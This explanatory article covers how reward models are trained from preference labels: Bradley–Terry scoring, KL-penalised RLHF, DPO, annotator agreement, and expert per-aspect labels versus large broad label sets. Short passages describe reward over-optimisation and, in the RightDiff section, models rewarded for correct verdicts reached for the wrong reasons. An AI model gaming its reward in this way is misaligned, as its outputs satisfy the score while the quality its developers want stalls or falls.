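# Reward models trained on expert judgements of separate aspects of quality

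## How a reward model is learned from preferences and used in training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model, called the generator, which may produce text, images or something else. Developers use the scores to train the generator. They need a reward model when no program can check the output, as with a short story, which has no correct answer. Most reward models are trained on human choices. Annotators compare two outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer, and a neural network learns to score the preferred kind of output higher. A general reward model learns from the choices of a broad group of annotators across many topics and gives one number for overall preference.

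The choice of judges can greatly affect the preferences a reward model learns from. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to write short literary passages in the manner of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same task from the same instructions. Judges then compared 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine passage, without knowing which was which. The writers served as expert judges, though never of their own work, and 131 people recruited online served as lay judges. By majority vote, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay readers preferred it in 44.0%.

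The judges' written reasons help explain the gap. In one pair, an expert praised a passage for its idiosyncratic narrator, whose internet slang made the character believable. A lay reader had to reread that passage and chose the other one because it was clear and simple.

The gap between expert and lay preferences can change with the model and its training. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete books of 30 of the authors, both experts and lay readers came to prefer the machine's text. But for the models that were only prompted, a reward model trained on the lay readers' choices would have pushed a generator towards prose that trained writers mostly reject.

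Graphic design, law and translation may pose the same problem. One response is to have experts judge several named aspects of each output (for fiction, say, voice, imagery and pacing) and to train a reward model to score each one. The question is whether this produces a better training signal in specialised fields than cheaper sources, such as overall choices made by a broad pool of annotators or written criteria that a general language model applies on its own. The answer depends largely on how training uses human choices once they have been converted into numbers.

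### From choices to a score

The standard pipeline took its familiar form at OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then compared the fine-tuned model's outputs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the fine-tuned model further to score well on it.

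Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that people find relative judgements natural, while absolute ratings carry more information but are harder to collect. Ouyang and colleagues made comparisons even easier to collect by asking people to rank between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs within a ranking overlap heavily, so the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They had to process each prompt's pairs together instead.

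The usual rule for turning pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score $r$ and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If their scores differ by 1 point, the chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring output is 73%. It rises to 88% for a gap of 2 points and 95% for a gap of 3. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

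To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a small output layer, called a head, that returns a single number. (A network can carry several heads, one for each aspect.) The network scores both outputs in a labelled pair, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores assign to the annotator's actual choice:

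$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point lower. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. This is 0.73 for a pair that the model has the wrong way round by 1 point and about 0.05 for a pair that it has right by 3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

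The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The score therefore has no unit and no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero by hand, and chose it so that the example answers written by their contractors averaged 0. A reward of 2.3 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another output to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that such a score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that getting a real probability requires a separate calibration step.

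The score also comes without a reason. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of professional designers' preferences, gives the example of two layouts. One keeps the requested arrangement but gets the colours wrong, and the other follows the prompt but breaks the typographic hierarchy. Both can lose their comparisons and receive the same label. The network has to learn from thousands of such labels which features go with winning, and it will pick up any that do. If the answers people choose tend to be longer, length will raise the score, whether or not anyone wanted longer answers.

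The Bradley–Terry model also loses information about how annotators disagree. A 73% preference for A over B might mean that every annotator leans slightly towards A, or that 73% of them firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. The model fits a reward gap of 1 in both cases. This is tolerable if the 27% simply have different tastes, but more serious if they are the annotators who know the field.

### Putting the score to work

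The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The generator produces N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If four outputs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the system returns the first. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. This method doesn't change the generator's weights, so it requires no generator training, but each answer requires N generations. Developers can also fine-tune the generator on the selected outputs, which is called rejection sampling.

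Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the generator itself. The generator writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Almost every version subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity in training is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

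where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probabilities that the current generator and the starting model give to that output. Averaged over the generator's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart they are. Lambert reports that most implementations still use this KL penalty as of 2026.

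The constant $\beta$ sets how much the score must rise to justify a given drift from the starting model. Lambert shows that the generator that maximises this quantity multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales them to sum to one. If one output scores 1 point above another, ideal training multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Yet annotators would still choose the lower-scoring output 27% of the time. Training can therefore turn a mild preference in the data, or a mild error, into a near-absolute rule in the generator.

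Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rests on the same derivation run backwards: if the ideal generator follows from the reward, then the reward gap between two outputs follows from the generator's own probabilities. Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

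Training a model directly on labelled pairs raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model, and needs no reinforcement learning. Developers can still use a reward model to decide which output in each pair counts as chosen.

Reward over-optimisation happens when training raises the reward model's score while the true quality of the outputs stalls or falls. It can happen because the score is only an estimate of quality, learned from a limited set of comparisons. The estimate is too high for some outputs, and strong optimisation pushes the model being trained towards them.

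### Testing the reward model and its labels

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labelled pairs kept out of training in which the model gives the higher score to the output that the human chose. Random guessing would get 50%. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of particular people by splitting their contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the contractors whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% on the others.

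Whether 72% is good depends on how often people agree with one another. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training labels, and 77.3% among a separate group who supplied none. So the reward model predicted a training contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. Most of its apparent errors may be cases on which people differ.

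Percentage agreement flatters easy or lopsided tasks, because some agreement happens by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators differ on 27% of pairs and each chooses left and right equally often, chance alone would make them differ on 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.50, or 0.46. If they are instead marking images for errors and each flags one image in ten, chance would make them differ on 18%, so even 85% agreement gives an alpha of only 0.17.

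Kappa, another common statistic, makes a similar correction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a larger report of the same writing experiment, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) give a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 among expert readers and 0.08 among general readers when the machine passages came from prompting alone. The general readers barely agreed beyond chance, so their overall preference is a shaky basis for a reward model.

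Kendall's tau is the common measure of agreement between rankings. It is the number of pairs that two people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one designer ranks four posters A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and differ on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Without ties, tau converts directly to percentage agreement, so a tau of 0.2 means that two people order 60% of pairs the same way.

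When several people label each pair, a model's usual target is the majority label, and a natural benchmark is the single-rater ceiling, which is how well one person predicts that label. A model can exceed this ceiling by learning the preferences the panel shares without any one member's quirks, but it is a more realistic benchmark than 100%.

Zhu and colleagues calculated how often a designer agrees with the majority of a five-person panel. The panel was unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. A designer picked at random sides with the majority every time in a unanimous pair, 80% of the time in a 4–1 split and 60% of the time in a 3–2 split, which gives a weighted average of 74.1%.

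That figure is too high. Zhu and colleagues describe it as one designer's accuracy against the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 69% on it, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. If the designer's own vote is removed and a 2–2 tie among the others counts as half right, a 4–1 split still gives 80%, but a 3–2 split gives only 30%, because the three designers in the majority each face a tie and the two dissenters are outvoted. The ceiling calculated from the same data is then about 60%. A model that scores 61% on these designers' choices therefore looks about as good as a human designer, although it looks poor against the published ceiling.

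## The case for broad preference labels at large scale

If one trained designer predicts the judgements of the rest of a panel only about 60% of the time, a single expert label is noisy. Supporters of general reward models would rather collect far more labels from far more people, asking each person only which output they prefer.

People can choose the better of two answers without agreeing on a scoring scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that scoring each answer separately can work better than comparing pairs, but they used pairs because they could not hold their human and machine annotators to a shared standard for scores.

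An annotator choosing between two images also makes trade-offs that are hard to write down. Suppose one image contains everything in the prompt but looks flat, and another is beautiful but leaves out a dog the prompt asked for. An annotator who picks one has weighed the two faults, even if they can't explain how. With a list of aspects, somebody has to decide in advance what to include and how much each item counts. Qualities missing from the list go unscored, but they can still influence an overall choice.

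Cheap labels are noisy, but averaging many of them reduces the noise if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator picks the better of two images 65% of the time. The majority of 9 annotators is then right 83% of the time, and the majority of 19 is right 91% of the time. Averaging does not remove mistakes that annotators share. If each annotator picks the better image only 45% of the time, because most of them like a feature that makes images worse, the majority of 19 is right only 33% of the time. So this part of the case depends on ordinary annotators picking the better image more often than not.

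Another argument is that users are better judges than experts. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one. They trained a reward model, PickScore, on more than half a million of these choices. It scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices, compared with 68.0% for human "experts" and 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gave half credit for some ties. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about professional designers. A plausible explanation is that the person who typed the prompt knows what they were hoping for, while an outside judge has to guess. This applies less well to a client who orders a translation into a language they can't read.

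### Image reward models from 2023 to 2026

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built an early general reward model for images. Annotators from a data-labelling company saw between four and nine images for each prompt. They rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the whole set by preference, which produced 136,892 compared pairs. The reward model learned only from the overall rankings. It matched the human choice on 65.1% of test pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy only slightly, from 63.1% to 65.1%.

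Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), collected 798,090 choices from 57 contractors, whom they describe as average annotators with no special training in art appreciation. Agreement reached 93% when one generator was much better than the other, but fell to 65% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Broad labels are therefore most reliable for large differences in quality, while specialists often care about small ones.

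Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.17 million pairs for the next version, *HPSv3*. Some came from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had already made. For the rest, between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and the researchers trained only on pairs where the annotators' agreement gave more than 95% confidence in the label. This filter removes a lot of noise, but also the pairs on which informed people might differ from everyone else. Experts still had a part, since annotators had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs to qualify.

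HPSv3 was much more accurate than its predecessors, and most of the gain came from a stronger base model. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP, the older image-and-text model behind HPSv2, on the new data, it reached 63.5% on their test set, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters reached 66.3%, and one with 7 billion reached 76.9%. So the new labels didn't improve CLIP's accuracy, and helped only when the model was larger and more capable.

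*HPSv3++* (June 2026) adds 212,000 pairs of images, all from a recent generator called Qwen-Image. For each prompt, annotators picked the best and worst of six images twice, once for following the text and once for aesthetic quality, rather than giving a single overall preference as before. The stated reason is that the two often conflict, though an overall choice was supposed to resolve that conflict. The reward model still combines both kinds of label into one score, but the leading series of general image reward models has moved some way towards labels by aspect.

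The table shows accuracy on HPSv3's test pairs.

| Reward model | Human choices | Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | BLIP | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 583,747 | CLIP | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | CLIP | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 76.9% |
| HPSv3++ | 212,000 more than HPSv3 | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 86.7% |

The last jump came after a second stage of training, not directly from the new labels. The model scored 76.5% on this test after training on the labels and 86.7% after the second stage, which added unlabelled images from generators of different strengths and taught the model to estimate how capable the generator was. Part of the gain may come from recognising which generator made an image, but not all of it can, because accuracy also rose on pairs from a single generator. On the new dataset's own tests, HPSv3++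 scores 88.1% for following the text and 79.1% for aesthetics, against about 73% and 75% for HPSv3. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of both models, because the researchers had dropped any pair on which both HPSv3 and a language-model judge disagreed with the human.

HPSv3++ was also a better training reward than HPSv3. The researchers trained Qwen-Image once with each reward model, using the same settings. Twelve people compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The results were more mixed on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image combines objects as the prompt asks. The FLUX.1-dev generator's score rose from 0.870 to 0.903 with HPSv3++ and fell to 0.825 with HPSv3. The score of SDXL, an older generator, fell from 0.869 to 0.831 with HPSv3++ and to 0.803 with HPSv3.

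### Text reward models and the effect of scale

The Skywork-Reward series, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, is the most successful attempt to do the same for text. Its first version used about 80,000 pairs. For the second, Liu and colleagues pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people carefully checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human labels as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, then collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no further human work.

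The resulting models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and had at most 8 billion parameters. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. It also predicted chatbot users' choices 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the earlier one.

Quantity alone did not achieve this. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points in one experiment. In another, human checking added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. The most useful labels came from people with written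 guidance and the means to check facts, which is closer to expert annotation than to a crowd's first impressions. This weakens the claim that many cheap labels are enough.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell steadily as the training data grew. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, the largest model improved consistently and the smallest did not improve. This is good evidence that a large enough model can extract real knowledge of quality from casual votes.

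Scale also reduced the model's reliance on length. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters had chosen the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. With more data, its accuracy rose on pairs where voters had chosen the shorter answer and held steady on the others.

On subjective tests, however, more data did not help. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because some judges like long, detailed answers, while the model was learning to prefer concise ones. When they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still did not help. Skywork's gains on real users' choices suggest that curated data can help with subjective preferences, so forum votes may be the wrong kind of label for them.

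The same study offers the best support for using one model in every domain. The researchers trained one model on 800,000 pairs from all of Stack Exchange and another on pairs from its mathematics forum alone. The mathematics model scored 62.9% on chatbot users' choices, and the general model scored 62.8%. Their scores were also close on the other benchmarks. The qualities people reward in mathematical answers seem to carry over to answers on other subjects.

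### What the benchmarks measure

Most claims about general text reward models rest on a few benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) measures pairwise accuracy on prompts with one better and one worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Top models soon reached about 95%, and the scores stopped being informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models in training.

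*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the first RewardBench, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. For most items the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so chance is 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and keeping to the topic. A sixth group has several equally good answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score red and green about the same, and both well above a wrong answer. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model led the published table with 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

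A reward model's score on the new benchmark predicts well how it will perform in best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. The score is much less predictive for reinforcement learning, where reward models with quite different scores often produced equally good generators.

For specialised domains, the choice of test items matters more. Malik and colleagues avoided questions of taste and used answers whose quality they could verify. A model can therefore do well on RewardBench 2 even if its scores for short stories or poster layouts are unreliable.

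### Learning which differences matter

The newest general reward models are designed to identify why one answer is better. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) trained a language model to write out its comparison of two answers before giving a verdict. The model lists the differences between the answers and marks each one as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers against each criterion, and picks a winner. The model writes a new list of aspects for every pair, so nobody has to supply one.

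The model first learned this format from 50,000 examples written by a much larger language model. It then went through reinforcement learning on 5,000 close comparisons, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times R_{\text{alignment}}$$

The first term is 1 if the model picks the answer that the human label prefers and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of the reference reasons for the preference, taken from the larger model's analysis, that the model found. A model that picks the preferred answer and fully matches three of four reasons gets 0.75, and one that picks the wrong answer gets 0.

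When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the rate of verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. When they also used the second term, it fell to 5.1%. The increase is a problem for anyone relying on overall choices alone.

RightDiff scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge content correctly despite differences in style. Chen and colleagues say it beats all open-source reward models, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. The Skywork model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 93.7% and 82.6%, and even the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat RightDiff on both tests. So in late 2026, a model trained on 26 million curated pairs to give only a score still does better on these benchmarks than one trained on about 55,000 pairs to reason explicitly.

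RightDiff's definition of a material difference may also work poorly in some fields. A difference counts as material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or compliance with explicit instructions. Stylistic differences are immaterial unless the prompt asks about style. That is reasonable for a question about tax law, but in fiction or graphic design, style may be most of what an expert judges.

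### What this position predicts

If the case for broad labels is right, a general reward model should get better at predicting experts' choices as its base model and training data improve, even without labels from lawyers or designers. A model trained on a few thousand expert labels might predict those choices better at first, but the next general model should match it.

Expert labels could still be useful as a small addition at the end of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on 7,000 carefully made comparisons, with and without first training it on forum votes. Training on the votes first raised its accuracy on one coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%, and the benefit was generally smaller when the fine-tuning set was larger. On this view, broad data supplies most of what a specialised reward model needs, and any remaining gap between general models and experts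 should shrink with each generation of models.

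## The case for expert labels on separate aspects, and how such a reward model is built

A reward model trained on overall choices can learn only from what its annotators noticed, and people without training in a specialised field miss some faults.

Translation researchers have compared lay and professional judges for years. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an experiment covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did, both for fluency (how naturally the text reads) and for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it carries). The crowd workers also corrected very little. The suggested explanation is that people who don't know translation may not see the small differences that make one wording more suitable than another.

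In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), crowd workers also favoured literal translations, which are easy to check against the original, and gave low ranks to human translations that paraphrased it. Professional translators saw that the paraphrases were correct and ranked them above the output of every machine system. The machine translations in both studies were much weaker than today's, but the remaining faults in better translations are probably harder for a lay judge to spot.

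Giving lay annotators a list of criteria solves only part of the problem. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a researcher who had not worked with the communities behind the criteria labelled images and sometimes misread the criteria. For example, the researcher took one criterion to forbid any embellishment.

Specialists may also see the same faults as everyone else but weigh them differently. An overall choice combines what a judge saw with how much each thing mattered to them, so it doesn't show which of the two made judges disagree.

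### Two drafts of a translation

Suppose two drafts translate a contract. Draft A reads smoothly but mistranslates "the buyer may cancel" as "the buyer must cancel". Draft B is stiff but translates the clause correctly. A translator scores each draft out of 10 for fluency and for accuracy, and each draft's reward is a weighted sum of its two scores.

| | Fluency | Accuracy | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
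|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Draft B | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

Draft A scores higher overall if fluency gets more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the weight, and draft B scores higher if fluency gets less. Two people who agree on every score can therefore disagree about which draft is better if they weight fluency differently.

A pairwise preference label records only the winner. If three in four annotators care mostly about fluency and choose a fluent mistranslation (A) over an accurate but stiff translation (B), the Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of about 1.1 in A's favour. Training then pushes the generator towards fluent mistranslations. Specialists would choose B, but their label wouldn't show that B won on accuracy, so a reward model could just as easily learn from it to reward stiff prose.

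Per-aspect scores record both that draft A is better written and that draft B is more accurate, so a developer can see what to fix in each. The developer can also change the weight given to each aspect later without collecting new labels, for instance to train one generator for contracts and another for advertising.

Conflicts between aspects seem to be common. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models compare answers to questions about images, using the three most relevant aspects for each question. In 36% of about 414,000 pairs, at least one of the three verdicts differed from the overall preference, though some of those verdicts were ties.

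Language models produce pairs much like the two drafts when they revise their own translations. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with literary texts in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* Human judges preferred the revised version for fluency 98% of the time, but their preferences on adequacy were much more mixed. In one test, the language model DeepSeek-V3 polished translations without looking at the source text. According to a language-model judge, fluency rose by 2.0 points and accuracy fell by 3.8. The overall score fell by only 0.8, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

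### Choosing the aspects

Supporters of broad labels object that a list of aspects will leave something out. The usual answer is to get the list from practitioners and check it against real outputs.

Zhu and colleagues chose their aspects of graphic design by interviewing designers from the group that later did the judging. The designers treated mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography as separate. They also named qualities they could check against the prompt, such as whether the design had the requested colours and layout. Typography is on the list twice, once for the craft of the lettering, such as font choice and spacing, and once for whether the design contains the right words, spelled correctly. A poster can do well on one and badly on the other. Zhu and colleagues also collected overall preferences.

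Some professions already have a list of separate aspects of quality. Translation, for example, has Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for classifying errors by type (such as accuracy, fluency, style or terminology) and by severity.

Creative writing had no standard scheme for classifying the faults of machine prose, so in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built one from writers' edits. They asked eight writers from graduate creative-writing programmes to edit 25 machine-written paragraphs each. The writers marked each passage they disliked, rewrote it, and described the problem in their own words. This produced about 1,600 edits with 50 labels, many of which overlapped. One writer's "Show don't tell", for example, was close to another's "Unnecessary because implied".

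Two of the researchers grouped the labels independently, discussed their differences, and kept only categories that at least four writers had used. Seven remained:

- awkward word choice and phrasing
- poor sentence structure
- unnecessary or redundant exposition
- cliché
- purple prose, meaning overly ornate writing
- lack of specificity and detail
- inconsistent tense

Eighteen writers then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded. The resulting dataset, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits. The first four categories on the list account for 83% of the edits, in similar proportions for all three models. The writers could also choose "Other", but did so only 10 times.

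So the list seems to cover most of what writers would change line by line. It may miss problems of plot, pacing or character development, because these rarely show up in a paragraph of about 200 words.

The writers also scored each paragraph's overall quality before editing it. Higher-scoring paragraphs needed fewer edits for cliché and awkward wording than lower-scoring ones, but about as many for redundant exposition and lack of detail. The overall score therefore did not reliably indicate quality on at least two of the seven aspects.

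### Recording the judgements

The simplest way to judge an aspect is to score it, but people use the same scale differently. In LAMP, one writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 out of 10 and another's was 2. Chakrabarty and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each writer's scores to a common average and spread.

Another solution is to tie each number to examples. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a reward model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in June 2026. Annotators score each image from 1 to 5, in half points, on match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A 4 means one or two subtle defects, and a 3 means more obvious errors in the main subject or clearly visible loss of quality. The annotation document shows 15 to 20 example images for every whole-number score on every aspect, so an annotator can score a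 new image by finding the examples it most resembles. The team adds difficult cases as they come up and replaces examples that turn out to be atypical.

Annotators first score each image on its own. They then compare images that have the same prompt and the same rough score, and move an image up or down by half a point if they can tell that it is better or worse than the others. Quality-control staff review the results, and the team trains the model only on scores from annotators whose audited accuracy is high enough.

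This document is too long for a reward model to consult each time it scores an image. With 15 examples per score, the images alone would take about 307,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. So the model has to learn the standard from the annotators' scores. Jin and colleagues don't describe these annotators as artists or photographers, so Z-Reward is better evidence for the value of careful guidance than for the value of expertise.

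Rankings avoid the problem of harsh and lenient scorers. Zhu and colleagues showed designers two of four images at a time, asked which was better on a given aspect, and ranked the four by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the choices. However, a ranking can't show that all four images are bad. Each aspect also had its own set of 80 prompts, which makes it less likely that a designer's opinion of an image's colours will affect the typography ranking. But it also means that nobody can use these rankings to work out which aspects led a designer to prefer an image overall.

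Professional translators often mark errors directly in the text. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) uses a version of MQM that deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A sentence with one major error and three ordinary minor ones therefore loses 8 points. The marks show where each error is and what kind it is, and a method called Fine-Grained RLHF uses such marks to reward or penalise separate parts of a text.

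A checklist breaks the judgement into yes/no questions. The image reward model VisionReward, for example, uses about 63. But a long list of small items can miss what makes the work good as a whole. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers came closer to the intended quality order when they chose between two documents than when they scored itemised criteria, and they took less than half the time.

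Edits are the richest form of label because each one in LAMP records where the problem is, what kind it is, and how a writer would fix it. Each edit also produces a preference pair for training, with the edited version as the preferred one. When 12 of the writers later ranked versions of paragraphs they hadn't seen, they put the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The third version, edited by a language model, usually came in between.

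The categories were less reliable than the edits. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. On average, 57% of the text that one writer marked overlapped with another's marks, but only 23% did when the category also had to match. For example, two writers marked the same phrase, in which numbers were "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and shortened it, while the other called it redundant and deleted it. Both descriptions are fair, and both edits improved the sentence, but a reward model with a score for each category would learn different things from the two labels.

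### One network, several scores

Most reward models with per-aspect scores share one large network. It reads the prompt $x$ and the output $y$ and produces a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, that represents them. Each aspect $k$ has its own head, which in the simplest case is a list of weights $w_k$:

$$s_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot f(x,y)$$

$s_k$ is the score for aspect $k$. A head has few weights compared with the whole network, so it can learn from relatively few labels. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions for effort, evidence and grounding, froze a language model with 20 billion parameters and trained only the heads. Together, the heads take up about 300 megabytes of memory. Zhu and colleagues also trained small heads, using the designers' rankings.

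If annotators gave numerical scores, the usual choice is regression, which penalises the squared difference between the model's score $s_k$ and the annotator's score $r_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_k m_k\,(s_k - r_k)^2$$

$m_k$ is 1 if an annotator scored aspect $k$ and 0 otherwise, so the training data can include outputs that annotators scored on only some aspects.

If annotators compared outputs, each aspect gets its own Bradley–Terry loss:

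$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\sum_k m_k \log \sigma\big(s_k(x,y_k^{+}) - s_k(x,y_k^{-})\big)$$

Here $y_k^{+}$ is the output that won on aspect $k$ and $y_k^{-}$ is the one that lost. The winner can differ between aspects. For the two drafts, A is the winner in the fluency term and B is the winner in the accuracy term.

Suppose the translator gave the drafts 9 and 6 for fluency, and a model scores them 8 and 7. The regression loss is 1 + 1 = 2, and the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31. If the model's scores are 3 and 2 instead, the regression loss rises to 52, but the Bradley–Terry loss is still 0.31 because the gap between the model's scores hasn't changed. Regression therefore trains the model to reproduce the annotators' scale, along with any inconsistencies in how they use it. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the order of each annotator's scores, so it doesn't matter if one annotator gives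 a 7 where another would give a 2.

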